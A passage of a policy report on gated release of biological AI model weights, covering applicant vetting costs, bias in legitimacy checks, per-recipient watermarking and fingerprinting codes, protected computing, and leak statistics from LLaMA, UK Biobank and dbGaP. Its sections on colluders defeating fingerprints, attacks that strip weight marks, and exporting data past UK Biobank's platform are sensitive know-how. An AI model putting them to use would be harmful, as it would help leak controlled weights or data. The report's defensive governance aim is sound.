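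Refusing everyone from unfamiliar places would be unfair, and it wouldn't solve the problem, because people at famous universities can also misuse a model. Feldman and colleagues say that no access control fully prevents misuse by insiders. They hope monitoring would catch some of it, but that doesn't help a developer that has sent out the weights.

#### People who change jobs

A check covers the applicant's circumstances only on the day they apply. Hugging Face grants access to individual users, not organizations, so a researcher who moves to a drug company keeps the same account and approval. The AlphaFold 3 download works similarly if the applicant used a personal Google account. The developer doesn't automatically learn about the move in either case.

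A developer could make approval expire each year. On Hugging Face, the developer can do this by resetting a request, which cancels the user's access, emails them and makes them apply again. The reset prevents new downloads and updates the developer's records, but it doesn't remove the copy a researcher has already downloaded. Annual renewal therefore works best for a model the developer keeps improving, because people who want the next version have a reason to reapply.

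### Lessons from flu data and DNA orders

Biologists have used checks like these for years in two other settings. GISAID, a database of flu and other virus genomes, requires users to register with an institutional email address and agree to its terms, as Carter and Butchello describe. Companies that make DNA to order check a customer's affiliation when the sequence is harmless, and ask for more when it resembles part of a pathogen or toxin. They often ask for documents proving that the institution is legitimate and a signed approval from its biosafety officer, which is more than NTI asks for even at level 4.

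There don't appear to be published figures on how often either check lets the wrong person through. That is a serious gap, because people often cite these systems as proof that managed access works. They are clearer evidence that many scientists will put up with registration.

GISAID's history offers some evidence on enforcement. In March 2023, it suspended several scientists' accounts after they published an analysis of samples from the Wuhan market linked to early COVID-19 cases. GISAID said they had broken its terms, which they denied. GISAID could act quickly because it knew whose accounts they were, but the scientists had published under their own names and already had the data. The episode also shows how much power a gatekeeper has when it interprets its own rules.

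The best-known test of DNA companies took place in 2024. With the FBI's approval, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 pandemic flu virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. Because the fragments were disguised, the test mainly measured how well companies recognize dangerous sequences. If a company's software flagged nothing, its staff had no reason to start the stricter customer checks, so the result doesn't show that customer checks fail 95% of the time.

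DNA companies also have an advantage over developers who release weights. They can check the customer again with each order, and they can learn something about the purpose from the sequence. A developer sends every approved applicant the same file, once, and has only the application to judge them by.

### Staff time for 1,000 applicants

Carter and Butchello don't estimate how long their checks take. The minutes in this table are assumptions, chosen to show how quickly the work grows.

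| NTI level | Checks added, with assumed staff minutes | Total minutes per applicant | Hours for 1,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Automated email check (0), affiliation (5) | 5 | 83 |
| 3 | Video call, including scheduling (20), scientific record (10) | 35 | 583 |
| 4 | Project documents (30), contact with a colleague (25) | 90 | 1,500 |

One person working 40 hours a week would need about two weeks for level 2, 15 weeks for level 3 and 38 weeks for level 4. If the assumed times are double the real ones, level 4 would still take 19 weeks.

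Popular models would need far more review time. Meta received over 100,000 requests for LLaMA in less than five months. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take more than 8,300 hours, or about a year's work for five people, and the level 3 checks would take more than 58,000 hours. A gate for a general-purpose language model will therefore either check people superficially or turn most of them away without properly reviewing their requests, whereas thorough checks could be feasible for a specialized biological model with a few thousand users.

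Applications also tend to arrive soon after the release. If 500 of the 1,000 came in the first week, the level 4 checks would take 750 hours, or a week of full-time work for 19 people. A developer with two reviewers would need more than nine weeks to clear the backlog. It would be under pressure to rush, and the applicants it rushed through would keep their copies permanently.

Sharing the checks would save many hours. If the same 1,000 people applied for ten level 3 models from ten developers, separate checks would take about 5,800 hours. A common platform could check everyone once, in 583 hours, and then confirm that the license terms suited each person. Carter and Butchello recommend that funders pay for such platforms and for tools that help reviewers verify applicants. University vouching also reduces the developer's hours, but mostly by shifting the work to the university.

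Small academic labs would struggle most with these costs. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that even level 2 could be hard to maintain at places with little money or high staff turnover. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a blog post by a University of Virginia academic who serves on promotion committees, adds that researchers have little reason to try. It took years to persuade such committees to give credit for open-source software, and most of them still wouldn't consider a managed release a comparable achievement. A young scientist who gates her model does extra work for the public's benefit and may get less credit than a colleague who just posts the weights.

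### Who gets turned away

Researchers at rich, well-known universities can more easily show that they are legitimate. They have an institutional email address, a page on the department's website, recent publications and a grants office that answers inquiries. Someone equally capable at a new institute in a poorer country may have a Gmail address and no grant. Carter and Butchello warn that measures of legitimacy are often biased against such researchers, particularly in the Global South.

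Most of the people a reviewer refuses could be honest researchers from unfamiliar institutions. Suppose, for example, that 10 of 1,000 applicants plan to break the license, and the reviewer catches eight of them. Of the 990 honest applicants, 200 work at institutions the reviewer doesn't know. The reviewer wrongly refuses 20% of these 200 but only about 1% of the other 790. That makes 56 refusals, of which 40 are honest researchers from unfamiliar institutions and eight are honest researchers from familiar ones. Two people who plan to break the license still get the weights.

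Carter and Butchello argue that reviewers should accept different kinds of evidence. Their checks allow membership of a relevant group, or just a reasonable explanation, in place of an institutional address. One of their interviewees wanted a person rather than an automated check to make the decision, and another wanted free or cheap access for all legitimate users. Carter and Butchello also argue that a hosted model is more accessible in practice than a downloadable one, because users need less expertise, don't need expensive computers, and face lighter checks.

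Hosted access is the best of these options for a scientist who only wants predictions. It is less useful to one who needs to examine the weights, keep patient data on her own machines or work with an unreliable internet connection. Some hosted services let users train the model further on their own data, which would otherwise require having the weights.

Flexible rules also have drawbacks, since a reviewer with discretion can be persuaded by a false explanation, and two reviewers may treat the same applicant differently. Carter and Butchello want flexible criteria, applied consistently. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, faces the same difficulty with a planned AI platform whose users will need stricter verification for riskier tools. Carter and Olsen, in *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI’s Pandemic Preparedness Engine*, call for clear,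 objective criteria set in advance. Participants at a March 2026 workshop in Nairobi, which CEPI held with the World Health Organization's Africa office, wanted decisions about trusted users to depend on context, under representative, transparent governance.

A developer can partly achieve both by publishing its criteria and the kinds of evidence it accepts, having a second person review every refusal, and giving a reason for each one. This would add staff time only for applicants it was about to turn away. In the made-up example, spending half an hour on each of the 56 refusals would take 28 hours.

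Under current gates, rejected applicants often don't learn why. A Stanford laboratory that asks for proof of ethics training before sharing its medical models complained in *Gated Models*, a post on Hugging Face's forum, that it couldn't tell applicants what was wrong with their forms. The website had no box for a reason, and a reason sent through the programming interface didn't appear. Hugging Face's guide now says applicants can see a reason of up to 200 characters. Reasons matter because a rejected user can't apply again unless the developer reopens the request, so a small mistake on the form could exclude someone permanently.

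Nationality and politics also complicate these checks. In *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, a user called hallowheart asked Meta to reconsider refusing them access to one of its image models. The user listed an affiliation with China's Harbin Institute of Technology and described a plan for non-commercial robotics research. The post doesn't include Meta's reason for refusing, and nobody has confirmed the user's claims. But the institute is on the US Entity List, so a host that followed the Know Your Scientist proposal would refuse all the institute's researchers, whatever they were working on. Such a rule is quick to apply and treats everyone at the institution alike, but it excludes many people who pose no risk.

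Some legitimate researchers may never apply. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees said scientists might be reluctant to identify themselves for fear that their research interests would make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. Others said foreign users might not trust a platform run by the US government. A developer that collects names, employers and project plans could ease some of these worries by saying who can see the records and when it will delete them. Google says only that it may keep AlphaFold 3 applicants' records "for an extended period of time."

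## Delivering copies that can be traced

An applicant may still leak the file even if the developer checks applicants carefully. If each recipient gets a slightly different copy, the developer can trace a leaked file to its original recipient. AlphaFold 3 is the main example. Google DeepMind puts a different identifier in each applicant's file and records downloads.

Google has not explained how the identifier works. It could be a label attached to the file or a pattern in the weights themselves. Nobody outside the company seems to know whether it would survive file conversion or further training, or whether Google has ever used it to trace a leak. Keeping the method secret makes the identifier harder to remove, but it would also make it harder for an accused researcher to challenge a match.

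Film studios mark the "screener" copies they send to critics before a release so that they can trace them. After the LLaMA leak, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organization, cited this practice and suggested hiding a similar mark in a model.

### Labels and hidden codes

A label is information stored alongside the weights, such as a recipient's number at the start of the file. The personal download link in the leaked LLaMA files worked as a label, although Meta probably didn't intend it as one. Labels are free and don't change the model's predictions. But a label can be lost by accident, for example when a program saves only the weights in a different format.

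A hidden code is part of the weights. The developer writes the recipient's number in binary, as a string of bits, and counts each 1 as +1 and each 0 as −1. It then assigns every bit its own group of n weights. A secret key records the groups and gives each weight a random sign, also +1 or −1. For weight j in the group that carries bit i, the recipient's copy contains

W′ⱼ = Wⱼ + α · bᵢ · sⱼ

where Wⱼ is the original weight, bᵢ is the bit, sⱼ is the secret sign, and α is a number small enough to have little effect on the model's output. Without the key, the changes look like random noise.

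To read a bit from a leaked copy W*, the developer subtracts the original weights and measures how well the remainder correlates with the secret signs:

rᵢ = (1 / αn) · Σ sⱼ (W*ⱼ − Wⱼ)

If nobody has altered the copy, every term in the sum equals α · bᵢ, so rᵢ is exactly +1 or −1. Further training changes the weights, but those changes are unrelated to the secret signs, so they mostly cancel out in the sum, while the mark adds up. If the changes are random and typically 100 times as large as α, then with a million weights per bit, rᵢ would typically be off by only 0.1, and the developer could still easily tell +1 from −1.

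The method depends on the developer keeping the key and the unmarked original private. That rules out giving a favored partner a clean copy.

### How many bits a code needs

Fourteen bits can number 2¹⁴ = 16,384 recipients, but they leave no spare bits for detecting or correcting errors. If each bit has a 3% chance of being misread, all 14 will be right only about 65% of the time. And if 10,000 of the 16,384 numbers are in use, most wrong readings will match another real recipient.

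Developers can add extra bits to a hidden message so that errors in it can be detected and corrected. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, hid a 128-bit message with error correction in a single layer of a language model. The change to each weight was tiny. By their formula, a mark spread over a million weights would change each one by 0.6% of the layer's standard deviation. After they trained the model further on 1.2 million tokens (words or pieces of words), fewer than 3% of the hidden bits were wrong, and the error correction recovered the whole message.

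Computing the mark took a tenth of a second on one high-end chip. At that speed, a developer could compute marks for 10,000 recipients in about 17 minutes, plus the time to load and save the files. Brown and colleagues meant the mark to record where and when an organization had stored a copy, in case someone stole it, but it could hold a recipient's number. They did not test whether the mark would survive a deliberate attempt to remove it.

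### When recipients combine their copies

Two recipients who compare their files can see where the files differ, and mixing the two may produce a copy that matches neither. Suppose Ana is recipient 6, or 0110 in binary, and Ben is recipient 5, or 0101. Their codes differ in the last two places, so a mixture could read 0111. That is the code for recipient 7, Carla, so the developer would accuse her even though she was not involved.

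*BlackCATT* (2026) studies models that several organizations train together, each holding its own marked copy. Ordinary marks identified a single leaker about as well as the paper's own method did, but they failed to identify leakers who had combined their copies.

In the late 1990s, long before anyone leaked a language model, Dan Boneh and James Shaw designed a code for tracing copies whose length grew with the fourth power of the number of colluding recipients. Gábor Tardos later reduced this growth to the square of that number and proved that no code's length could grow more slowly, according to *Nearest neighbor decoding for Tardos fingerprinting codes* (2019).

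In a Tardos code, the developer picks a secret probability for each position and gives each recipient a 1 there with that probability, so 1s are rare at some positions and 0s are rare at others. When a copy leaks, the developer scores every recipient's code against it, and a match on a rare value is much stronger evidence than a match on a common one. An innocent recipient's score should stay near zero because their code had no influence on the leaked copy. Recipients who compare their files to disguise a leak can't all keep their scores that low. They can't see the marks where their codes agree, so they leave those unchanged, and every other bit has to come from at least one of them.

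*The Blob* (2020), a paper on tracing leaked files, gives the approximate length needed to catch at least one colluder:

L ≈ (π²/2) · c² · ln(U / P)

Here c is the number of colluders, U is the number of recipients, and P is the acceptable chance of accusing anyone innocent. For 10,000 recipients, three colluders and a chance of one in 1,000, this comes to 4.935 × 9 × 16.118, or about 716 bits. Increasing the number of recipients to 100,000 would add only about 100 bits. Planning for ten colluders among the original 10,000 recipients would take almost 8,000 bits in total.

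These figures are approximate. Tardos's original construction used 100 in place of π²/2, which would require about 14,500 bits for the same three colluders. *Discrete Distributions in the Tardos Scheme, Revisited* (2013) explains that later work reduced the constant to about 4.93, but only for large groups, so a developer guarding against three colluders might need a somewhat longer code. A longer code would fit easily, since even the small ESM3 model has nearly two million weights for each of the 716 bits.

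### Experiments on language models

Researchers have tried per-recipient marks on several language models since 2025, using three different approaches.

In *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) hid each user's code in the part of the model that turns words into numbers, without further training.

In *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Liu, Shin and Wang (2026) marked each licensee's copy of a model with its own code. They worked with models that send each piece of text through only a few of their many subnetworks. Each code had 16 positions with four possible values each, and they trained a small set of weight changes for each value at each position, 64 sets in all. To make a licensee's copy, they added the 16 sets that matched its code to the original weights. This allows about 4.3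 billion codes without retraining the model for each recipient.

In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give unusual answers to secret questions. A developer can recognize its model by asking those questions through a website, without obtaining the leaked file.

| Study | Models | Scale | Effect on accuracy | After ordinary fine-tuning or compression |
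|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, Phi-3 4B, Gemma 2B | Error rates calculated for 100,000 users | Llama 3's average on ten tests stayed at 65.6 or slightly higher | After fine-tuning, 98.8% to 99.96% calculated success; after compression to 4 bits per weight, 100%, except 84% for Gemma |
| Liu and colleagues | Five models, the largest with 30 billion weights | 10,000 licensees, all identified from unaltered copies | Kept 96.9% of the original accuracy on four tasks | After fine-tuning, at least 98% of code positions readable; after compression to 4 bits, all of them |
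| Nasery and colleagues | Mainly Llama 3.1 8B | 24,576 secret questions in one model | No significant drop | After fine-tuning, over 60% of 8,192 questions still worked |

Marking a model lowers its accuracy slightly on average, but the loss varies. In Liu and colleagues' tests, one model's coding score fell from 55.8 to 49.9, and another's reading score fell from 45.7 to 38.3. *EmbTracker* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a typical loss of 1–2% for identity-specific marks in jointly trained models. Even when a mark does not lower accuracy, two laboratories have slightly different models, which could make it harder for one to reproduce the other's result exactly.

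Guo and colleagues calculated a 0.007% chance of matching a fine-tuned Llama 3 to the wrong user when there are 100,000 users. This assumes that each of 50 marked places gives independent evidence. The real error rate could be higher if ordinary training disturbs many of those places together.

All three methods can identify some colluders. Guo and colleagues could detect up to eight in their best setting. Nasery and colleagues gave each question to a random selection of copies and almost always caught at least one of three colluders among 2,048 recipients, provided each copy held about 500 questions. With 10,000 licensees, Liu and colleagues identified every member of groups of up to five, or up to 20 with a larger code. Their standard code has only 32 bits, whereas the Tardos formula requires about 2,000 to catch five colluders. However, a Tardos code is meant to work however colluders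 combine their copies, and Liu and colleagues tested only one simple way of combining them.

Someone with some skill who knows that a file is marked can weaken the mark. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, bypassed ten recently published schemes while keeping the models useful. Heavy retraining can also weaken marks unintentionally. *OpenStamp* (2026) tested watermarks that show up in a model's writing, and all of them became harder to detect as Llama 2 7B trained on up to 60 million more tokens, 50 times as many as Brown and colleagues used. Hidden marks are therefore most useful against someone who passes on a file without thinking about the marks, as the LLaMA leaker apparently did.

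A developer choosing a method should also check what its tests measured. *ZK-Trace* (2026) points out that proving who made a model, identifying who received it and surviving later changes are separate abilities. It also notes that DeepMarks, a well-known method, gives no limit on false accusations for groups of any size. A developer that means to accuse a named researcher needs that limit more than a high success rate.

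### Marks in protein models

The language-model results may not carry over to biology, where a small change in the output can matter more. In *FoldMark*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2024) trained several protein models to hide a user's code in the structures they produced. A developer could then trace a published structure to a user without seeing the weights that produced it.

FoldMark's success at identifying users depended heavily on the model. With 10,000 users, it identified the right one 99.6% of the time for MultiFlow but only 82.4% of the time for ESMFold. With 100,000 users, ESMFold's rate dropped to 45%. A 16-bit code also raised ESMFold's average error by about 15%, from 2.24 to 2.57 ångströms (ten-billionths of a meter). Many structural biologists would refuse a copy with 15% more error, particularly if they could download an unmarked alternative for free.

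*MARCO* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) watermarks proteins without retraining the model that generates them. A separate network slightly adjusts the structure at each generation step, without changing the model's weights. This suits a developer that runs the model for its users, but it puts no identifier in a weights file. Chen and colleagues also mention SynthIDBio, another recent protein watermark, which can't carry a multi-bit code and so couldn't distinguish one recipient from another.

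A code that the developer reads directly from the weights shouldn't need to distort the output as much as FoldMark does. Google may have done something like this for AlphaFold 3, but it has published no figures on accuracy or survival.

### Who keeps the copy inside a university

How precisely a mark can trace a copy depends on how the university handles the file. Many researchers run AlphaFold 3 on a cluster, a set of powerful computers that hundreds of people share. On the second page of its request form, Google asks whether the applicant plans to give other researchers access, for example through a centrally managed cluster, so it seems to accept shared copies if it knows about them.

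Several universities have chosen personal copies instead. Boston University says that each user must request, download and use their own copy, and tells applicants to answer "No" to the question about sharing. The University of Hong Kong (HKU) and the University of Münster's *AlphaFold* guide give the same instructions. The file is only about 1 GB, so storing hundreds of copies costs very little.

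Iowa State University keeps a list of the people who can load AlphaFold 3 on its cluster. It adds researchers after they read the terms, tick a box and submit a form.

Suppose 200 people at a university use the model and a copy leaks. The mark on a personal copy would point to one person, while the mark on a shared copy would point only to the university's application, and the university would have to use its own logs to narrow down the 200 names. But personal copies also mean 200 separate files, and some owners may set the permissions incorrectly. Boston University lets users keep the file in a project folder, which the rest of a research group can often read, so a dozen people may have access to a "personal" copy.

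Even with an access list, anyone who can run the model can usually also copy the weights file and take it with them when they leave, because on most clusters a program runs with its user's permissions.

A university could run the model through a service account that alone can open the weights. Researchers would submit their sequences to a queue and collect the predictions. The university would then have only one file to protect and a record of every job. This wouldn't suit the few researchers who want to change the model.

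### Keeping the weights off the researcher's machine

A developer can avoid many of these problems by not handing out the file, most simply by offering hosted access instead. Google DeepMind's terms for the hosted version of AlphaGenome forbid users from sharing their login credentials, even with colleagues. If users obey this rule, each account's log records only one person's work.

Hosted access doesn't suit researchers who need to examine the weights or keep patient data on their own machines, and it can limit what other researchers study. The AlphaFold Server supports fewer ligands (molecules that bind to a protein) and fewer chemical modifications than the downloadable model, according to Google DeepMind. If the host updates the model or shuts it down, nobody outside the host can repeat an old experiment.

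A protected computing environment gives researchers more freedom. The researcher logs in to a remote computer that holds the weights, and can run the model, examine it and train it further there. The computer has no open connection to the internet, and a person or a program reviews anything the researcher wants to take out. Health researchers already analyze sensitive patient records this way.

Checking what researchers export is easier for model weights than for patient records, because a prediction is usually much smaller than the model. If each researcher could export 10 MB a day, one researcher would need 100 days to move a 1 GB file. But someone has to pay for the computers and reviewers, and such a tight limit would delay honest projects with large results.

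The Center for AI Safety also suggests that developers encrypt the weights they send out. Ordinary encryption protects the weights only until the user runs the model, because the computer has to decrypt them to calculate with them. Some newer chips can decrypt the weights inside a sealed area of memory that the computer's owner can't read. The developer releases the key only after the chip has shown that it is running an approved program.

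| Arrangement | What researchers can do | What it prevents or makes difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Marked download | Run, examine and retrain the model on their own machines | Sharing the copy with outside collaborators |
| Encrypted copy on a secure chip | Run an approved program on private data | Examining or changing the model, or using older hardware |
| Protected environment | Run, examine and retrain the model remotely | Working offline, using data that can't leave a hospital, or publishing retrained weights |
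| Hosted access | Send inputs and receive predictions | Examining the model, using unsupported inputs, or repeating old results after an update |

A developer could offer hosted access to biologists who only want predictions, offer a protected environment to people who study the model itself, and reserve marked downloads for the few projects that can't use either. The developer would then have far fewer copies to trace.

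### What a match proves

As with LLaMA's download link, a match identifies an application but not the person who leaked the file. A colleague could have copied it from a shared folder, or a criminal could have used a stolen password. Many university passwords are for sale, so an accused researcher who blames a hacker may well be telling the truth.

The error rate of a tracing code doesn't cover these possibilities. A false accusation rate of one in 1,000 is the chance that the code identifies someone whose copy was not involved. If a thief posts Ana's stolen copy, the code will correctly identify the copy as hers.

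After a leak, the French AI company Mistral blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of its early access customers," as Liu and colleagues recount, and its chief executive said that the leaked file carried a watermark. A watermark of this kind can identify the customer, but finding the employee takes login records, interviews or a confession.

The accused could also blame the developer, which made the marked copy and may still have it. A staff member could have leaked the file, or the developer could have framed a critic. The developer can counter this by deleting each marked copy after delivery and by lodging the list of codes with an outside party before sending any copies. Chen and colleagues' MARCO similarly registers a time-stamped ownership record before marking any structures.

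An independent expert could then test the leaked file alongside several decoys, such as unmarked models and other recipients' copies, without knowing which was which. A correct result would be hard to dismiss as developer bias. It would not show who had access to the recipient's copy, which only the recipient and the university can answer. A license can make that question less important by requiring recipients to keep the file secure and report any loss. A researcher who left the file in an open folder would then have broken the terms, regardless of who took it.

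## Estimating the chance that a copy escapes

A mark helps a developer only after a copy has leaked. Before the release, the developer has to decide how many people to approve, which depends on how likely at least one of them is to leak the file. The calculation is simple if the developer knows how likely each recipient is to leak it, but nobody has measured that risk for gated weights. The best evidence comes from a few earlier releases and from how academics have treated restricted research data.

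### The basic formula

Let p be the chance that one recipient leaks the weights, whether on purpose, by accident or because someone steals the file. The chance that this recipient does not leak them is 1 − p. If n recipients act independently, the chance that none of them leaks is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Recipients | p = 1 in 100 | p = 1 in 1,000 | p = 1 in 10,000 |
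|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 39% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 200 | 87% | 18% | 2% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 5,000 | Over 99.9% | 99% | 39% |

A developer can also start from the risk it is willing to accept and solve for p:

p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

For the chance of a leak to stay at 5% with 1,000 recipients, each recipient's chance of leaking the weights (p) has to be about 1 in 19,500. With 50 recipients, 1 in 1,000 is low enough.

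The number of people who could leak the weights, n, is easy to underestimate. If a developer approves 50 laboratories and a dozen people at each can open the folder with the weights, n is 600. If each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the file, the chance of a leak is 45%. Counting only the 50 laboratories would give 5%.

The chance of a leak also grows with the time recipients keep the file. If p is each recipient's annual risk of a leak, 50 recipients who keep the file for five years have a 22% chance of at least one leak. Recipients who delete the file when their project ends reduce this chance.

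### When recipients differ or share a risk

Suppose 990 of 1,000 recipients are careful, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking the file, and the other ten are careless, each with a 1 in 20 chance. The chance of at least one leak is 46%. Rejecting the ten careless applicants would cut it to 9%, while rejecting ten at random would barely change it. Checking applicants therefore reduces the risk a lot if it identifies the careless ones, but very little if it only confirms that they work at a university.

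Some risks affect many recipients at once. If the 1,000 recipients work at 100 universities and the main danger is a hacker who takes everything on a university's cluster, there are 100 separate risks rather than 1,000. If the risk is 1 in 1,000 per university, the chance of at least one leak is about 10%, compared with 63% for 1,000 separate risks of the same size.

Public interest in a model can make every recipient more likely to leak it. Suppose the model is equally likely to stay obscure or become famous, and each recipient's chance of leaking it is 1 in 10,000 if it stays obscure and 19 in 10,000 if it becomes famous. The average is 1 in 1,000, but the chance of at least one leak among 1,000 recipients is about 10% in the first case and 85% in the second. The overall chance is about 47%, which is far from the chance in either case.

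### How much traceable copies might help

Per-copy identifiers could lower p by making recipients afraid of getting caught, but they can deter only deliberate leaks by people who know their copy is marked. Suppose p is 1 in 1,000, half of that risk comes from deliberate leaks, and the identifiers deter 80% of those. Then p falls to 6 in 10,000, and the chance of at least one leak among 1,000 recipients falls from 63% to 45%. If every leak were deliberate, the chance would fall to 18%.

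No one has measured how well marks deter people from leaking weights. The watermark in the leaked Mistral file evidently did not stop the leaker, who may not have known it was there. A developer that wants a mark to deter leaks has to tell recipients about it, as Google does on the AlphaFold 3 form.

### The record of restricted releases

LLaMA leaked within a week, but other gated models have lasted longer. The table lists six other releases in which a developer gave weights to a limited group. "None known" means that no leak became widely known, though one may have happened.

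| Release | Gate | Recipients | Time to leak | Source of leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest version (OpenAI, 2019) | Research partnerships | Four institutions announced | None known before the public release in November 2019 | None known |
| OPT-175B (Meta, May 2022) | Application, for non-commercial research | Undisclosed | None known | None known |
| GLM-130B (Tsinghua University, August 2022) | Application form | Undisclosed | None known | None known |
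| Stable Diffusion, research release (Stability AI, August 2022) | Application by researchers | Undisclosed | Less than two weeks | Never publicly identified |
| Mistral's early 70-billion-weight model (leaked January 2024) | Early-access customers | Undisclosed | About four months at most | A customer's employee, according to Mistral |
| AlphaFold 3 (Google DeepMind, November 2024) | Application, for non-commercial use | Undisclosed | None known after two years | None known |

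Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text, to researchers on August 10, 2022, and to the public on August 22. The weights leaked between those dates. The leak gave the public access less than two weeks early, which suggests that even a short wait for a popular model can tempt someone to leak it.

Meta released OPT-175B and LLaMA less than ten months apart and asked researchers to apply for each, so the two are useful to compare. OPT-175B was about as capable as GPT-3, but its weights took up some 350 gigabytes, so running it required several data-center chips. Meta had also let anyone download smaller versions of it. LLaMA was far more attractive to hobbyists because they could run it at home. Since the access rules were similar, the difference in demand is a likely reason for the different outcomes, although Meta may also have approved fewer people for OPT-175B.

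Counting LLaMA, three of these seven releases leaked, but that fraction is not an estimate of how often gated models leak. People remember releases that were famous or that leaked, and nobody keeps a list of the rest. Developers also rarely disclose how many people received the weights, which makes p impossible to calculate.

#### Why silence is weak evidence

A leak can stay private. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its model has leaked, and that 30% of leaks become public. If it hears nothing, Bayes' rule gives

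0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5) = 41%

The lack of a reported leak has hardly changed the estimate. If 90% of leaks became public, it would lower the estimate to 9%. Hearing of no leak is therefore more reassuring for a popular chatbot, whose leaker probably wants an audience, than for a specialized model that someone might pass to a single company.

Even perfect detection would not prove that recipients are safe enough. If 1,000 people hold a file and none leaks it, p could still be as high as 1 in 333, because a rate that high would produce no leaks 5% of the time. To show with the same confidence that p is below 1 in 19,500, a developer would need about 58,000 recipients and no leaks, and no gated biological model is likely to have that many recipients.

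### How researchers treat restricted data

Data archives have much longer records than gated models, and their users are also vetted academics who promise not to share a file. Although health databases differ from models, these records at least show how often and in what ways such users break that promise.

#### UK Biobank

UK Biobank holds health and genetic data on 500,000 British volunteers. It removes names and addresses before sharing the data with approved researchers. Its checks are stricter than those for most gated models. Staff look into each researcher's background and affiliation, review the project, and require the institution to sign a contract that forbids sharing.

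On April 14, 2026, an anonymous researcher told UK Biobank that someone was offering its data on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace. UK Biobank (2026) published an oversight committee's report on the case in June. Staff found more than 160 listings that mentioned the database. Most offered consulting or publicly available summaries, but three appeared to offer individual participants' records.

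The staff traced the data by comparing it with their internal records, including the coded participant numbers they had supplied to particular projects. These numbers worked much like a per-copy identifier:

- The first listing led to a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. The lead researcher said that a postgraduate who was not registered on the project had used a colleague's login.
- Another led to Tongji Hospital, where the lead researcher blamed a temporary employee who had also used a registered colleague's account.
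- The remaining listing was more confusing. A screenshot contained numbers from a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, but the dataset that the hospital obtained from the seller came from a different project, at Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. UK Biobank had no clear explanation in June.

UK Biobank could not independently verify the hospitals' accounts. If the accounts are right, UK Biobank had never approved at least two of the leakers, so better checks on applicants would not have stopped those two. The tracing led to a project rather than directly to a person, as it does with a marked file.

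The case also shows a weakness in protected computing environments. Since 2024, UK Biobank had required most researchers to analyze the data on its online platform, which blocked downloads of the original files. Researchers could still export their results, and nobody checked whether they contained participants' records. UK Biobank believes the sellers altered the data and then exported it. It estimated that checking exports by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, and it was still buying an automated system when the listings appeared.

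UK Biobank was already paying a company to monitor the internet and the dark web, but it learned of the sales only from the tip. An independent expert who reviewed the case concluded that UK Biobank might never have found out without it.

Researchers can also leak data by accident. Journals often require them to publish their code, and some scientists using UK Biobank uploaded participants' data along with it. In *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins* (2026), UK Biobank's chief executive said that it first found such a case in 2022 and that only a "small proportion" of its more than 20,000 approved scientists had done this, but he gave no number. UK Biobank now searches code-sharing sites daily and makes researchers run their code through a checking tool before they publish it.

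UK Biobank let about 1,500 institutions download data before it changed its policy, and about 700 had not confirmed that they deleted the data after their contracts ended. Some may have deleted it without saying so, but a developer that relies on a deletion clause should still expect to spend a lot of time chasing replies and not assume that the number of copies falls when projects finish.

The three listings involved data from four projects. More than 4,000 projects had received downloads by mid-2024, and UK Biobank has approved others since, so the known sales involved at most about 1 in 1,000 projects. This rough leak rate excludes accidental uploads and any unreported sales.

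Honest researchers also lost access because of these leaks. UK Biobank closed the platform on April 23 and told 28,582 researchers that it expected to reopen in early May. Caixin, a Chinese news outlet, reported that in November it was still waiting for official approval to reopen.

#### Genetic data from the US National Institutes of Health

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, runs dbGaP, an archive of genetic and health data. By July 1, 2018, it had approved 42,292 requests for data and identified 38 rule violations, or about 0.1%, according to NIH's *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations*.

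That percentage is a poor estimate of p because it mixes leaks with other mistakes, many of them by NIH itself or by the scientists who supplied the data. NIH's *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* (2018) describes the individual cases. It lists 24 under research use and data access. In seven of these, approved users did research outside what NIH had approved. In only three did an approved user expose data to people without approval:

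- One uploaded data to a sharing site, where three unapproved people downloaded it.
- One posted information about participants on a public database website.
- One gave data to a journal's editorial staff, who had asked for it as part of peer review.

None of the three descriptions mentions a sale or an attempt to harm anyone. The journal case is a useful warning for developers of gated models because a reviewer might reasonably ask for the weights to check a result. Developers should specify in the license whether recipients may give the weights to reviewers.

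Three exposures in 42,292 requests is about one per 14,100 requests. But one scientist often makes several requests. NIH's *Genomic Data Sharing* reports an earlier count of nearly 21,000 approved requests from more than 3,300 investigators, or about six each. If that ratio held until 2018, there were about 6,600 investigators, and about one exposure per 2,200 of them. Each investigator's staff and trainees could also use the data, so the rate per person with access would be lower.

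The real rates could be much higher. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, warned in April 2025 that NIH might be missing violations that researchers did not report. According to GAO, NIH had learned of the violations under review from researchers' progress updates, their own admissions or whistleblowers. The violations included for-profit research on data whose terms did not allow it, the kind of breach an academic-only license is meant to prevent. GAO recommended that NIH monitor compliance proactively. If NIH caught only one exposure in ten, the rate per investigator would be about 1 in 220.

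#### Withdrawn face datasets

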